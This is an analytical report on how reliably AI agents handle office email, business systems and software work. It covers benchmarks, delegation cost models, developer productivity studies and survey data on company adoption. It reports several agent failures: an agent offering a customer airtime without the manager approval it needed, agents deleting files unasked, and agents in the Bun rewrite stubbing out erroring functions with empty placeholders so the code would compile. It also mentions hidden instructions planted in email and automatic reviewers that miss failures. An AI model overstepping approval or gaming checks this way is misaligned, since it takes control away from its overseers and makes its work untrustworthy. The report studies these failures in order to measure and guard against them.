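Seventeen models scored between 0.23 and 0.70, where 1 means finding every task and doing it perfectly. The weakest models often failed to find tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120. Mid-ranked models found most of the tasks but often stopped before carrying them out. The strongest models lost most of their points while doing the work, usually when changing records in a business system.

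Sorting the mail is no longer the main difficulty for the best models. A company could reasonably have one of them produce a morning list of messages that need an answer, well before it lets the agent change the ledger. The cheap models are the ones that overlook requests, with GPT-5.4 mini missing 36 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash missing 32. If a company tried to save money by having a cheap model screen every incoming message and pass only the hard cases to an expensive one, the expensive model would never see the emails the cheap one overlooked.

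Chen and colleagues' simulated employees also have light workloads. The 120 tasks are spread over 94 workspaces, about 1.3 per workspace, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle the work of a clerk with forty open requests.

### Finding the facts behind a reply

Once the agent knows that the supplier is owed an answer, it has to find out whether the supplier is right. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much harder this search makes the task. They recreated a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, and two experts turned eight past events into tasks. In half of the runs, the agent received only the files that one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other half, it could see everything the employee could see, which for some employees was 775 files.

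The agents met 76.7% of the requirements with the small folder and 68.0% with the full set. When they found the relevant document, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the whole drop came from failing to find it. With only eight tasks, the true difference could be anywhere from one to almost sixteen percentage points.

The nine-point difference is smaller than the warnings about tests that supply everything in one folder might lead one to expect. It suggests that agents can often recover missing context if it exists somewhere they are allowed to look. Searching wouldn't have helped with the disputed invoice, because the accounts agent cannot open the purchasing manager's mailbox. The agent would have had to suspect that something was missing and ask a colleague.

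### Writing to other people

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work with colleagues in 100 simulated working days across 60 occupations. The agent has a mailbox, a chat program, a calendar and a folder of background material. Another language model plays the colleagues, who have their own aims and authority and sometimes press the agent or refuse it. Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the work technically simple. The hard part is knowing whose approval the agent needs, what it may tell a customer and when it should wait.

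In one task, the agent runs the schedule of a local television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and informed everyone who needed to know. In two of three runs, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to one. In one of these runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, would have shown that the offer needed approval.

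The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, passed 68.2% of its runs. It solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% in all three, so its results were inconsistent on about a third of the tasks. The agents as a group were weaker on discretion and fairness, where they passed 61.3% of the checks, than on technical matters, where they passed 92.8%.

People also have trouble with discretion. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same working days, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. This makes the agents' record look less alarming, since companies already let people with the same weakness write to customers. Agents would also probably do better on an ordinary day than these scores suggest, because each task in the final set was one that at least one of four leading models had failed during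 development.

Letting a model reason for longer reduced its failures to act when it should by 30%, but its failures to hold back when it should by only 10%. A model's score on an index of general capability correlated strongly with its performance on most checks (0.87) but weakly with whether it kept information confidential (0.30). Agents may therefore become much better at the clerical part of email without becoming much more discreet, and anyone who extrapolates from general benchmarks would miss that.

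### A nine-hour day

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines these demands. The test has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. During a nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests as they come in while moving a project forward across several departments. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to request that work in time and follow up. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets all its responsibilities and does nothing the rules prohibit.

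Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, Fable 5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%, so its lead over Gemini could be due to chance, though it is clearly better than the bottom thirteen.

The strict rule explains part of the gap, since a model that solves 15% of the days may still complete most of the work on nearly all of them. The rule makes sense for an unsupervised agent, because nobody would notice a forgotten request. If a clerk checked the work at the end of each day, missed duties would matter less, but prohibited actions would matter almost as much because they would already have taken effect.

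The 69.6% would be easier to judge with a human score for comparison. Office workers forget things too, and some would probably fail a day under this rule. Barres and colleagues compared their test with nine similar ones, including ORGWorld, and found that only theirs reported how people scored in the agent's place. They also point out that the colleagues in ORGWorld speak scripted lines. Colleagues who argue, or who answer a different question from the one they were asked, might make the day harder.

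Even so, Fable 5.2's result is evidence that agents can do more than isolated tasks. The model kept track of several duties at once through a whole simulated day without supervision, and usually got all of them right. The thirteen models that scored below 20% matter just as much for most offices, because a company that chooses a model by price may well end up with one of them.

### Acting on real accounts

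A wrong email does no harm in a simulation but can in a real mailbox, where the risk depends partly on the model and partly on the checks around it. OpenAI tested computer use on tasks it chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, an automatic check that can refuse an agent's action, Sol's score fell to 4.3%, nearly as large an improvement as switching to Astra without the check. Astra's score fell only slightly, to 1.8%.

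An automatic reviewer can only stop what it recognises as wrong. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade agents' working days without the list of specific checks, four of the models missed more than half of the failed runs. An offer of airtime looks like good customer service to anyone who doesn't know that the sales manager had to agree first. An automatic reviewer is therefore probably better at catching a deleted folder than a promise the agent needed approval to make.

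OpenAI says Astra fills in routine gaps by itself, asks the user when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. OpenAI's monitoring can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed the action. A company's administrator has to switch the model on before staff can use it. Chen and colleagues have Microsoft's research agent propose closing a request when a later email suggests that somebody has already dealt with it, and the agent then waits for the user to confirm.

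A hostile sender can hide instructions in an email, so an agent should treat everything it reads in a mailbox as information, never as instructions.

An approval step before sending protects against ordinary mistakes only if the person who approves knows something the agent doesn't. A clerk who sees "refuse the $750" and has never heard of the purchasing manager's agreement will approve the refusal. The purchasing manager would stop it, so routing disputed prices to the buyer who negotiated them would catch this error. A second check by someone in accounts would only add a delay.

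## How reliable must an agent be before work is handed over to it?

How reliable an agent must be depends less on the agent than on how much effort it takes to check its work and how much harm a missed error would do. An agent may be worth using even when a third of its work is unusable, as long as a clerk can check it quickly, but a success rate of 99% may be too low if nobody checks.

### Errors over many steps

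The calculation for the 20-requirement rubric also applies to the steps of a job. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n steps right in a row with probability p^n. An agent handling a disputed invoice in 20 steps would therefore get them all right 82% of the time at 99% per step and 36% of the time at 95%, the same figures as for the rubric. On this model, agents would usually fail at long jobs. Even at 99% per step, an agent would finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

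The model is too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as permanent. An agent that opens the wrong purchase order can see that the supplier's name doesn't match and open another. Xu and colleagues count "verification, recovery, and replanning" among the five core capabilities of a work agent. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. But an agent can repair only the errors it can detect, and it could not learn from the purchase order about a price agreed by phone.

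Mistakes also cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. For a given error rate per step, more jobs therefore come out perfect than p^n predicts, and the failures tend to be worse.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can see the clustering when they run the same task several times. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and ran each agent eight times on each task. The best agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of single attempts (Pass@1). It completed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) and 13.4% all eight times (Pass^8). If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about one in 90,000 all eight times. Instead, it completed a small group of tasks every time, a larger group only sometimes, and most tasks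 never.

Single-attempt scores have risen a lot since then. Mercor, the company that runs the test, now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on a revised version with 240 tasks. The latest repeated-run results for that version are from September, when GPT-6 Astra scored highest by completing 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, found that a model would sometimes search the office's messages and untangle the relevant instructions in one run, then not look for them in another. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, although it was told they might contain useful information. If such an agent worked in an accounts department, finding the email that settles a dispute would depend partly on chance.

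An agent that fails a task will often fail it again on a second attempt. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 100 everyday errands, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed 75.1% of the errands at least once and 48.8% all three times. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been 95% and 24%. The results imply that when Astra's first attempt failed, a second succeeded only about 23% of the time. A second attempt would probably succeed more often if a reviewer first told the agent what was wrong.

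Routine office work rarely involves exactly the same task twice, but it involves many similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency across similar tasks as well as repeats of the same one. It contains 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, each with three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

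Most of that drop comes from the variants rather than the repeats. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of questions correctly on one try and 93.8% four times in a row, so repeating a question hardly mattered. But it passed only 80.5% of the families of four questions, close to the 77.4% it would have scored if its success on one version had no bearing on the next. For a company, thirty complaints from thirty suppliers are more like variants than repeats, so a trial in which the agent handles three typical complaints perfectly is weak evidence about how it will handle a fourth.

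The 86% isn't an estimate of office reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters for scanned receipts but not for most email. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without tools, but nobody measured their consistency. About half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A company can find cases of the first kind by testing and send them to a person, but it can't tell in advance when the second kind will go wrong. Checking with a second model may not help much, because different models often failed the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

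### When delegation pays

Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of running the agent, v the cost of checking its work, and p the probability that the checker accepts the work. The company pays a + v every time. If the checker rejects the work, a person does the task from scratch for h. The expected cost of delegating is

a + v + (1 − p)h

and this is less than h when

p > (a + v)/h.

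Suppose a disputed invoice takes $60 of a clerk's time, the agent costs $3 to run, and a check takes $15 of somebody's time. Trying the agent first saves money if its work passes the check more than 18/60, or 30%, of the time. At a 65% pass rate, the expected cost falls to $18 + 0.35 × $60 = $39, including the clerk's time to redo rejected work. Forecasters usually track the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time, and both rates are well above this threshold. If a second attempt after a rejection has only a 23% chance of success, it isn't worth another $18, so the clerk should take over.

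The acceptance probability, p, depends on the checker's standard as well as the agent. In one errand that Koc and colleagues set, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 met every requirement. Most of the others failed only because the agent hadn't named all the files it relied on. For a company that doesn't need the file names, p would be much higher with the same agent, but the checker might need longer to verify each answer.

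The model costs little compared with the $15 check. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.19 per attempt and passed 61.4%, while Astra cost $1.10 and passed 62.5%. In the example, even an agent whose work always passed would cost $18 per invoice, nearly all of it for checking. Brand and Burnham expect work to shift towards checking in this way, as programmers have already found with code review.

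### Errors that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that the checker catches every error. Suppose instead that 2% of delegated invoices end with an unnoticed error that costs the company $2,000, for example by losing it a supplier. That adds an average of $40 to the cost of each invoice, raising it from $39 to $79, well above the $60 for a clerk. The agent still passes 65% of the time and costs the same to run, but the company should no longer use it for this task.

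Clerks make expensive errors too. If a clerk working alone makes the same $2,000 error 1% of the time, the unaided work costs $80 once errors are included, and the two options cost about the same. A company that assumes its clerks make no errors will reject some delegation that would have saved money. Few companies probably know how often their clerks make errors that go unnoticed.

Assuming the clerk makes no such errors, delegation stops saving money once the agent's rate of unnoticed errors exceeds about 1.05%, the point at which they cancel the $21 saving. To be 95% confident that an agent is below that rate, the company would have to examine about 285 invoices closely, even if it found no such errors. Tests with 56 or 100 tasks are too small to show this. Vidgen and colleagues, for example, found that agents deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. If an agent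 deleted files at that rate, a company testing it on 100 tasks would have only about an 11% chance of seeing it happen.

A checker who looks only at the finished work may also miss what the agent did along the way. Among the attempts in ShellBench that met every requirement for correct work, 11.2% broke at least one safety requirement, such as the requirement to keep private information out of a reply. This figure probably overstates the danger. An AI judge graded most of the tasks, and people who reviewed 17 of the safety failures it had recorded agreed with only 10. An agent can also fail a safety requirement through an omission that may do no harm.

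An agent must be far more reliable if nobody checks its work. Dropping the check saves $15 per invoice, so doing so makes sense only if the errors it would have caught cost less than $15 per invoice on average, beyond the cost of redoing the work. At an error rate of 35%, the average error would have to cost less than $43, while at 1% it could cost up to $1,500.

### Confident guessing

Errors are easier to manage when the agent flags questions it can't answer. A clerk can take over if the agent reports that it can't find the agreed price, but if it invents one, the checker has to spot the invention. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses factual questions to measure the tendency to invent answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

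In autumn 2026 the rates differed widely between leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had rates of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2 must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

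Fable 5.2 can still be the better choice for some jobs despite its high rate. An imaginary cautious model might answer half of the questions correctly, get 5% wrong and leave 45% to a person. If a person's answer costs $60, the cautious model is cheaper only when a wrong answer costs more than about $310. Below that, Fable 5.2 is cheaper because it answers more questions correctly. The test also requires models to answer from memory, whereas an office agent can look things up. The rates therefore measure how a model tends to behave when it lacks a fact, not how often it will lack one at work.

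Too much hedging is also a problem. Bennett and colleagues found that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers where the files supported only one, and they changed the grading so that such answers earn no credit. A finance manager who asks for last quarter's late payments wants one total. But hedging is right when the agent can't get the missing fact. If it can't see the purchasing manager's mailbox, its best possible reply about the disputed invoice is that the company owes the supplier either $750 or nothing, and that the purchasing manager would know which.

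### Which tasks go first

Simple tasks are not always the best ones to hand over. The invented figures below use the same rule and leave out unnoticed errors.

| Task | Cost if a person does it | Cost of running the agent | Cost of checking | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a standard reply from a complete file | $20 | $1 | $3 | 20% |
| Correct an address in one record | $4 | $0.50 | $3 | 88% |
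| Find the notice period in each of 40 contracts, with a bare list as the result | $200 | $5 | $160 | 83% |
| The same, with the relevant clause quoted beside each answer | $200 | $5 | $25 | 15% |

Correcting an address is the easiest of these tasks, but checking the correction takes most of the same work, because the checker has to open the same record and read the same letter. The task becomes worth delegating when a program can do the checking, or when a person checks only one record in ten and the company can accept an occasional wrong address. With the contracts, the checker can confirm a quoted clause in seconds but has to reread the contracts if the agent provides only a list.

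Companies can also limit the harm from errors. Backups let them restore deleted files, and an hour's delay on outgoing mail gives someone time to stop a bad letter. If ledger entries stay provisional until the end of the month, a clerk can reverse a mistaken one before anybody relies on it. An agent that is right most of the time may therefore be good enough to sort mail, draft replies that a person would read anyway and make provisional entries, so these tasks are natural places to start.

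Companies should hand over changes to suppliers' bank details much later, even though each change takes a clerk only a few minutes and an agent would nearly always make it correctly. Some of these requests come from fraudsters, and if each task saves $21, one misdirected payment of $50,000 would cancel the savings from about 2,400 tasks.

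## What has happened in software development?

Software developers have handed more of their work to agents than other office workers have, largely because mistakes in code are easy to find and undo. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. At the software company they studied, AI wrote about 90% of proposed code changes by April 2026, compared with very few before mid-2025. Developers now produce much more code, but the amount of finished software has grown far less.

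### Why code suits agents

Code is text, so an agent can change a program without operating a screen. Developers also had automatic tests long before they had agents. A test is a small program that runs part of the main one and compares the result with the right answer, for instance checking that 50 chairs at $180 come to $9,000. Large projects have thousands of tests, and an agent can run them after each change, read the failures and try again. Under the rule for when delegation is worthwhile, tests reduce the effort of checking. They also raise the chance that a reviewer accepts the work, because the agent fixes many of its errors before anyone sees them.

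Version control limits the harm from the errors that remain. It keeps every earlier version of every file, so a developer can restore yesterday's code in a minute. Restoring the code doesn't undo what a faulty program did while it was running, such as sending 3,000 customers the wrong bill.

Developers can also build their own tools. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, a developer can write a test or a standing instruction to prevent it, while an accounts clerk would probably have to ask the IT department. In May 2025 Microsoft began trying the coding agent from GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code, on the millions of lines of code behind its .NET software platform. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the agent proposed 878 changes in ten months and the team accepted 535. The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% once the agent had proper setup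 instructions, though better models may account for some of the increase. The agent did best at removing and tidying old code (84.7%) and worst at making programs run faster (54.5%).

### From ticket to release

Suppose a company's invoicing program charges tax to a tax-exempt charity. A support clerk describes the problem in a ticket, an entry in the developers' work list, and a developer assigns the ticket to an agent. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched. It finds that the program looks up exemptions by name and that the charity recently changed its name. It writes a test with a renamed customer, sees the test fail, switches the lookup to customer numbers and reruns all the tests until they pass.

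The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main code. A server runs the tests again, and a second AI model may comment on the change. A developer reads it, asks for corrections if needed, and then approves and merges it. Customers get the change with the next release. If it causes trouble, a developer can revert it, which means removing it with another pull request.

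People step in only occasionally while the agent works. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examines a sample of 13 million sessions from June 2026 with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant. Each user request set off a long loop of model calls and tool use, and sessions averaged nearly 60 model calls.

Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent wrote the tests itself. If it misunderstands a requirement, such as who is exempt from a rule, the code and the test may contain the same mistake, so the test passes anyway. The .NET team had this problem, and about two-thirds of the lines its agent added were tests.

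### Are developers faster?

The best-known early trial found that AI made developers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected to save time. Most developers did not yet use agents, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

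METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people who would have had to give up AI for half their work. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

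METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. Developers were most likely to withhold this kind of task from the experiment, so the result is consistent with METR's conclusion.

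A study by He and colleagues used a company's records instead of an experiment, so nobody had to give up AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

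AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could reflect better models and automated review, or something unrelated to AI. AI's effect could therefore be between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

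The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, which a public target also gives them a reason to do. They were active on only about one more day a month. The larger pull requests aren't necessarily worth more, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the extra code.

The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Part of this pattern may arise because productive people use AI more. AI adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This may help explain METR's first result, which came from mature projects. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. That is small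 compared with a developer's salary, but the cost per pull request had risen more than tenfold in nine months.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise, which is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has noticed yet, or about code that will be hard to change in three years.

### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their AI use, and compared adopters with similar developers. They measured coding activity in commits, the individual changes that a developer saves. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

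The number of projects rose by only 50%, however, and the number of releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. (LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, puts the rise in releases at 20%.) In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Counting releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more, as the larger pull requests in He and colleagues' study suggest it might. The app figures are harder to discount, although total use may not have risen because people have little time for more apps.

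Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. A standard formula shows what it implies. Let C be coding and H the human work of deciding, reviewing and releasing, both starting at 1. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, output is

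Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If coding rises by 180%, so that C = 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. If the capacity for human work also grew by half, output would rise by 80%. On these assumptions, a company with good coding agents would gain very little from better ones until it dealt with review.

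### What happens to review

The company that He and colleagues studied handled a 3.1-fold rise in pull requests mostly by having AI review more of them. The number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the company ended up producing about as many pull requests without human review as it had produced in total in early 2025.

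People also commented less on the code they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Some silent approvals follow a careful reading, but a reviewer with twice as many changes to review has less time for each. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

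Code doesn't seem to get less review merely because AI wrote it. He et al. found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. People who get the most out of agents therefore probably have their work reviewed least often.

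### Two large rewrites

A team can rely less on human reviewers if it has an exceptionally good automatic check. In 2026, two teams each wanted to move a working program into another programming language without changing what it did. They had such a check because they could compare the new program's behavior with the old one's.

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used agents to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes 11 days of nearly continuous work by up to 64 copies of Claude. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults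 and another fixed them. The reviewing copies saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing the agents' instructions, and rarely corrected code by hand. This supervision mattered because the agents began to interfere with each other's files about two minutes into the full run. Later, when told to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Bun's tests contain about a million individual checks, so they would eventually have exposed the placeholders. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged.

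Bun estimates that the AI cost about $165,000 at list prices and that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. One occurred because Rust, unlike Zig, left a line of code out of the version for users while keeping it in the version for developers.

GitHub took longer, replacing one component at a time and releasing its product throughout. Over 14.5 weeks, it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub estimated that the work took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of working time.

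GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the changes and built the connections to other programs. No one read all the code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests. They average more than 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the median at He and colleagues' company.

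GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic owns Bun, so both companies benefit from reporting success. The estimates of what the work would have taken without AI also come from the engineers who led it. But people are using the new programs, and Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June. Sumner says Bun would never have attempted the rewrite by hand, so the agents made a new project worthwhile rather than saving three engineers' salaries.

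### Code with a company's own rules

Most changes to a program can't be copied from an older version. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private code licensed from companies, with eight attempts per task. The best agent in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33.8%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

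In one task, a company's invoices omit tax. Some of the businesses it serves set their own rate, some need an outside tax service to look up the rate for the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report the problem but still issue the invoice. Invoices between European companies must show both VAT numbers. An agent could write neat code that handles four of these rules and still produces incorrect invoices.

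This seems to be why agents can translate half a million lines of code but fail at a much smaller job. A million checks defined the right behaviour for Bun, while the agent in the billing task had to infer it from the request, the existing code and outside services.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is only four attempts out of 80. Newer models would probably score higher. The result is compatible with AI writing 90% of a company's changes, because developers choose which tasks to hand over and can correct an agent halfway through, while the agents in Real-SWE worked alone.

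### How far other office work resembles coding

In finance, customer support and administration, automatic checks cover less of what matters than they do in software.

| Work | What a program can check | What it would miss | Can the company undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Whether the books balance and an invoice matches its order | A price agreed by phone | A ledger entry, yes; a payment, often not |
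| Customer support | Whether a refund matches the purchase | Whether the reply answered the question | Seldom, once the customer has read the reply |
| Administration | Whether a form is complete and its dates are possible | An exception that nobody wrote down | Usually, until another office acts on the record |

Finance is probably closest to software. Matching payments to invoices resembles a coding task with good tests, because a payment either agrees with its invoice or doesn't. That kind of check wouldn't catch a mistake on the disputed invoice, because the books still balance if the agent wrongly refuses the $750.

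Past cases could partly fill the gap, much as the old version of Bun did for the new one. An accounts department could give an agent last year's disputes as they first arrived, then compare its decisions with the clerks'. With little effort, this would reveal whole categories of error before the agent touched a live account. But it would also mark the agent's correct decisions as errors where the clerk had been wrong, and the files would still lack the phone calls that explained some of the decisions. Engineer's Codex makes a similar point about software rewrites, in which agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

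Office workers have less control over their tools than developers do, but agents may narrow that difference. A clerk who can't program can ask a coding agent for a small program that flags any invoice whose price differs from the last order. With each such check, a little more of the work can be tested automatically.

The less encouraging findings from software may carry over to office work more easily than the gains. Many offices run on old systems, and He and colleagues found little benefit in old code. Their company had paid for AI tools without limits and still needed ten months to reach its target. Managers who must approve payments or letters can become a bottleneck, as code reviewers did. Handing their approvals to a second model is riskier when nobody can undo the result.

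Doubling output would also mean something different in an accounts department. Developers nearly always have more features to build and faults to fix, so they can use the time they save to produce more software. An accounts department can't process more invoices than its suppliers send. Once it has cleared its backlog, any further gain has to come as faster replies, fewer errors or fewer hours of work.

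## How far have companies got in using agents?

Estimates of the share of companies that used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and estimates of the share using agents vary even more. Most of the variation comes from differences in who answered the surveys and what counted as use. Large companies now commonly use agents somewhere in the business, but most small ones don't, and few companies of any size let agents work without human checks.

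### Why the figures disagree

The largest survey, run by the US Census Bureau, draws on a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the wave covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That was the last wave to ask about "AI". Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead since 19 October, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, so later results may not be comparable.

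An earlier change of wording raised measured AI use from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose accounts clerk drafted letters with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then asked about AI use in "any of its business functions".

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether one counts companies or the people who work in them. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs, according to TechInformed. In October, 40.7% of these companies used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees, according to Willison's chart, which averages six waves. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 answers to the Census survey from last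 winter. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports a much higher figure, 78%, from a survey of executives that also weights firms by employment. TechInformed suggests that firm size helps explain the gap between this and the Census figure of 18%, but weighting the Census answers by employment raises them only to 32%, so most of the gap must have another cause. Executives probably know about contracts and projects that the person filling in a government form does not. They may also be counting trials, or their own use of a chatbot. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms were actively using AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

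Payment records don't depend on what people know or remember. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that spending measures adoption better than surveys do. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and a business with a single $20 subscription counts as having paid for AI.

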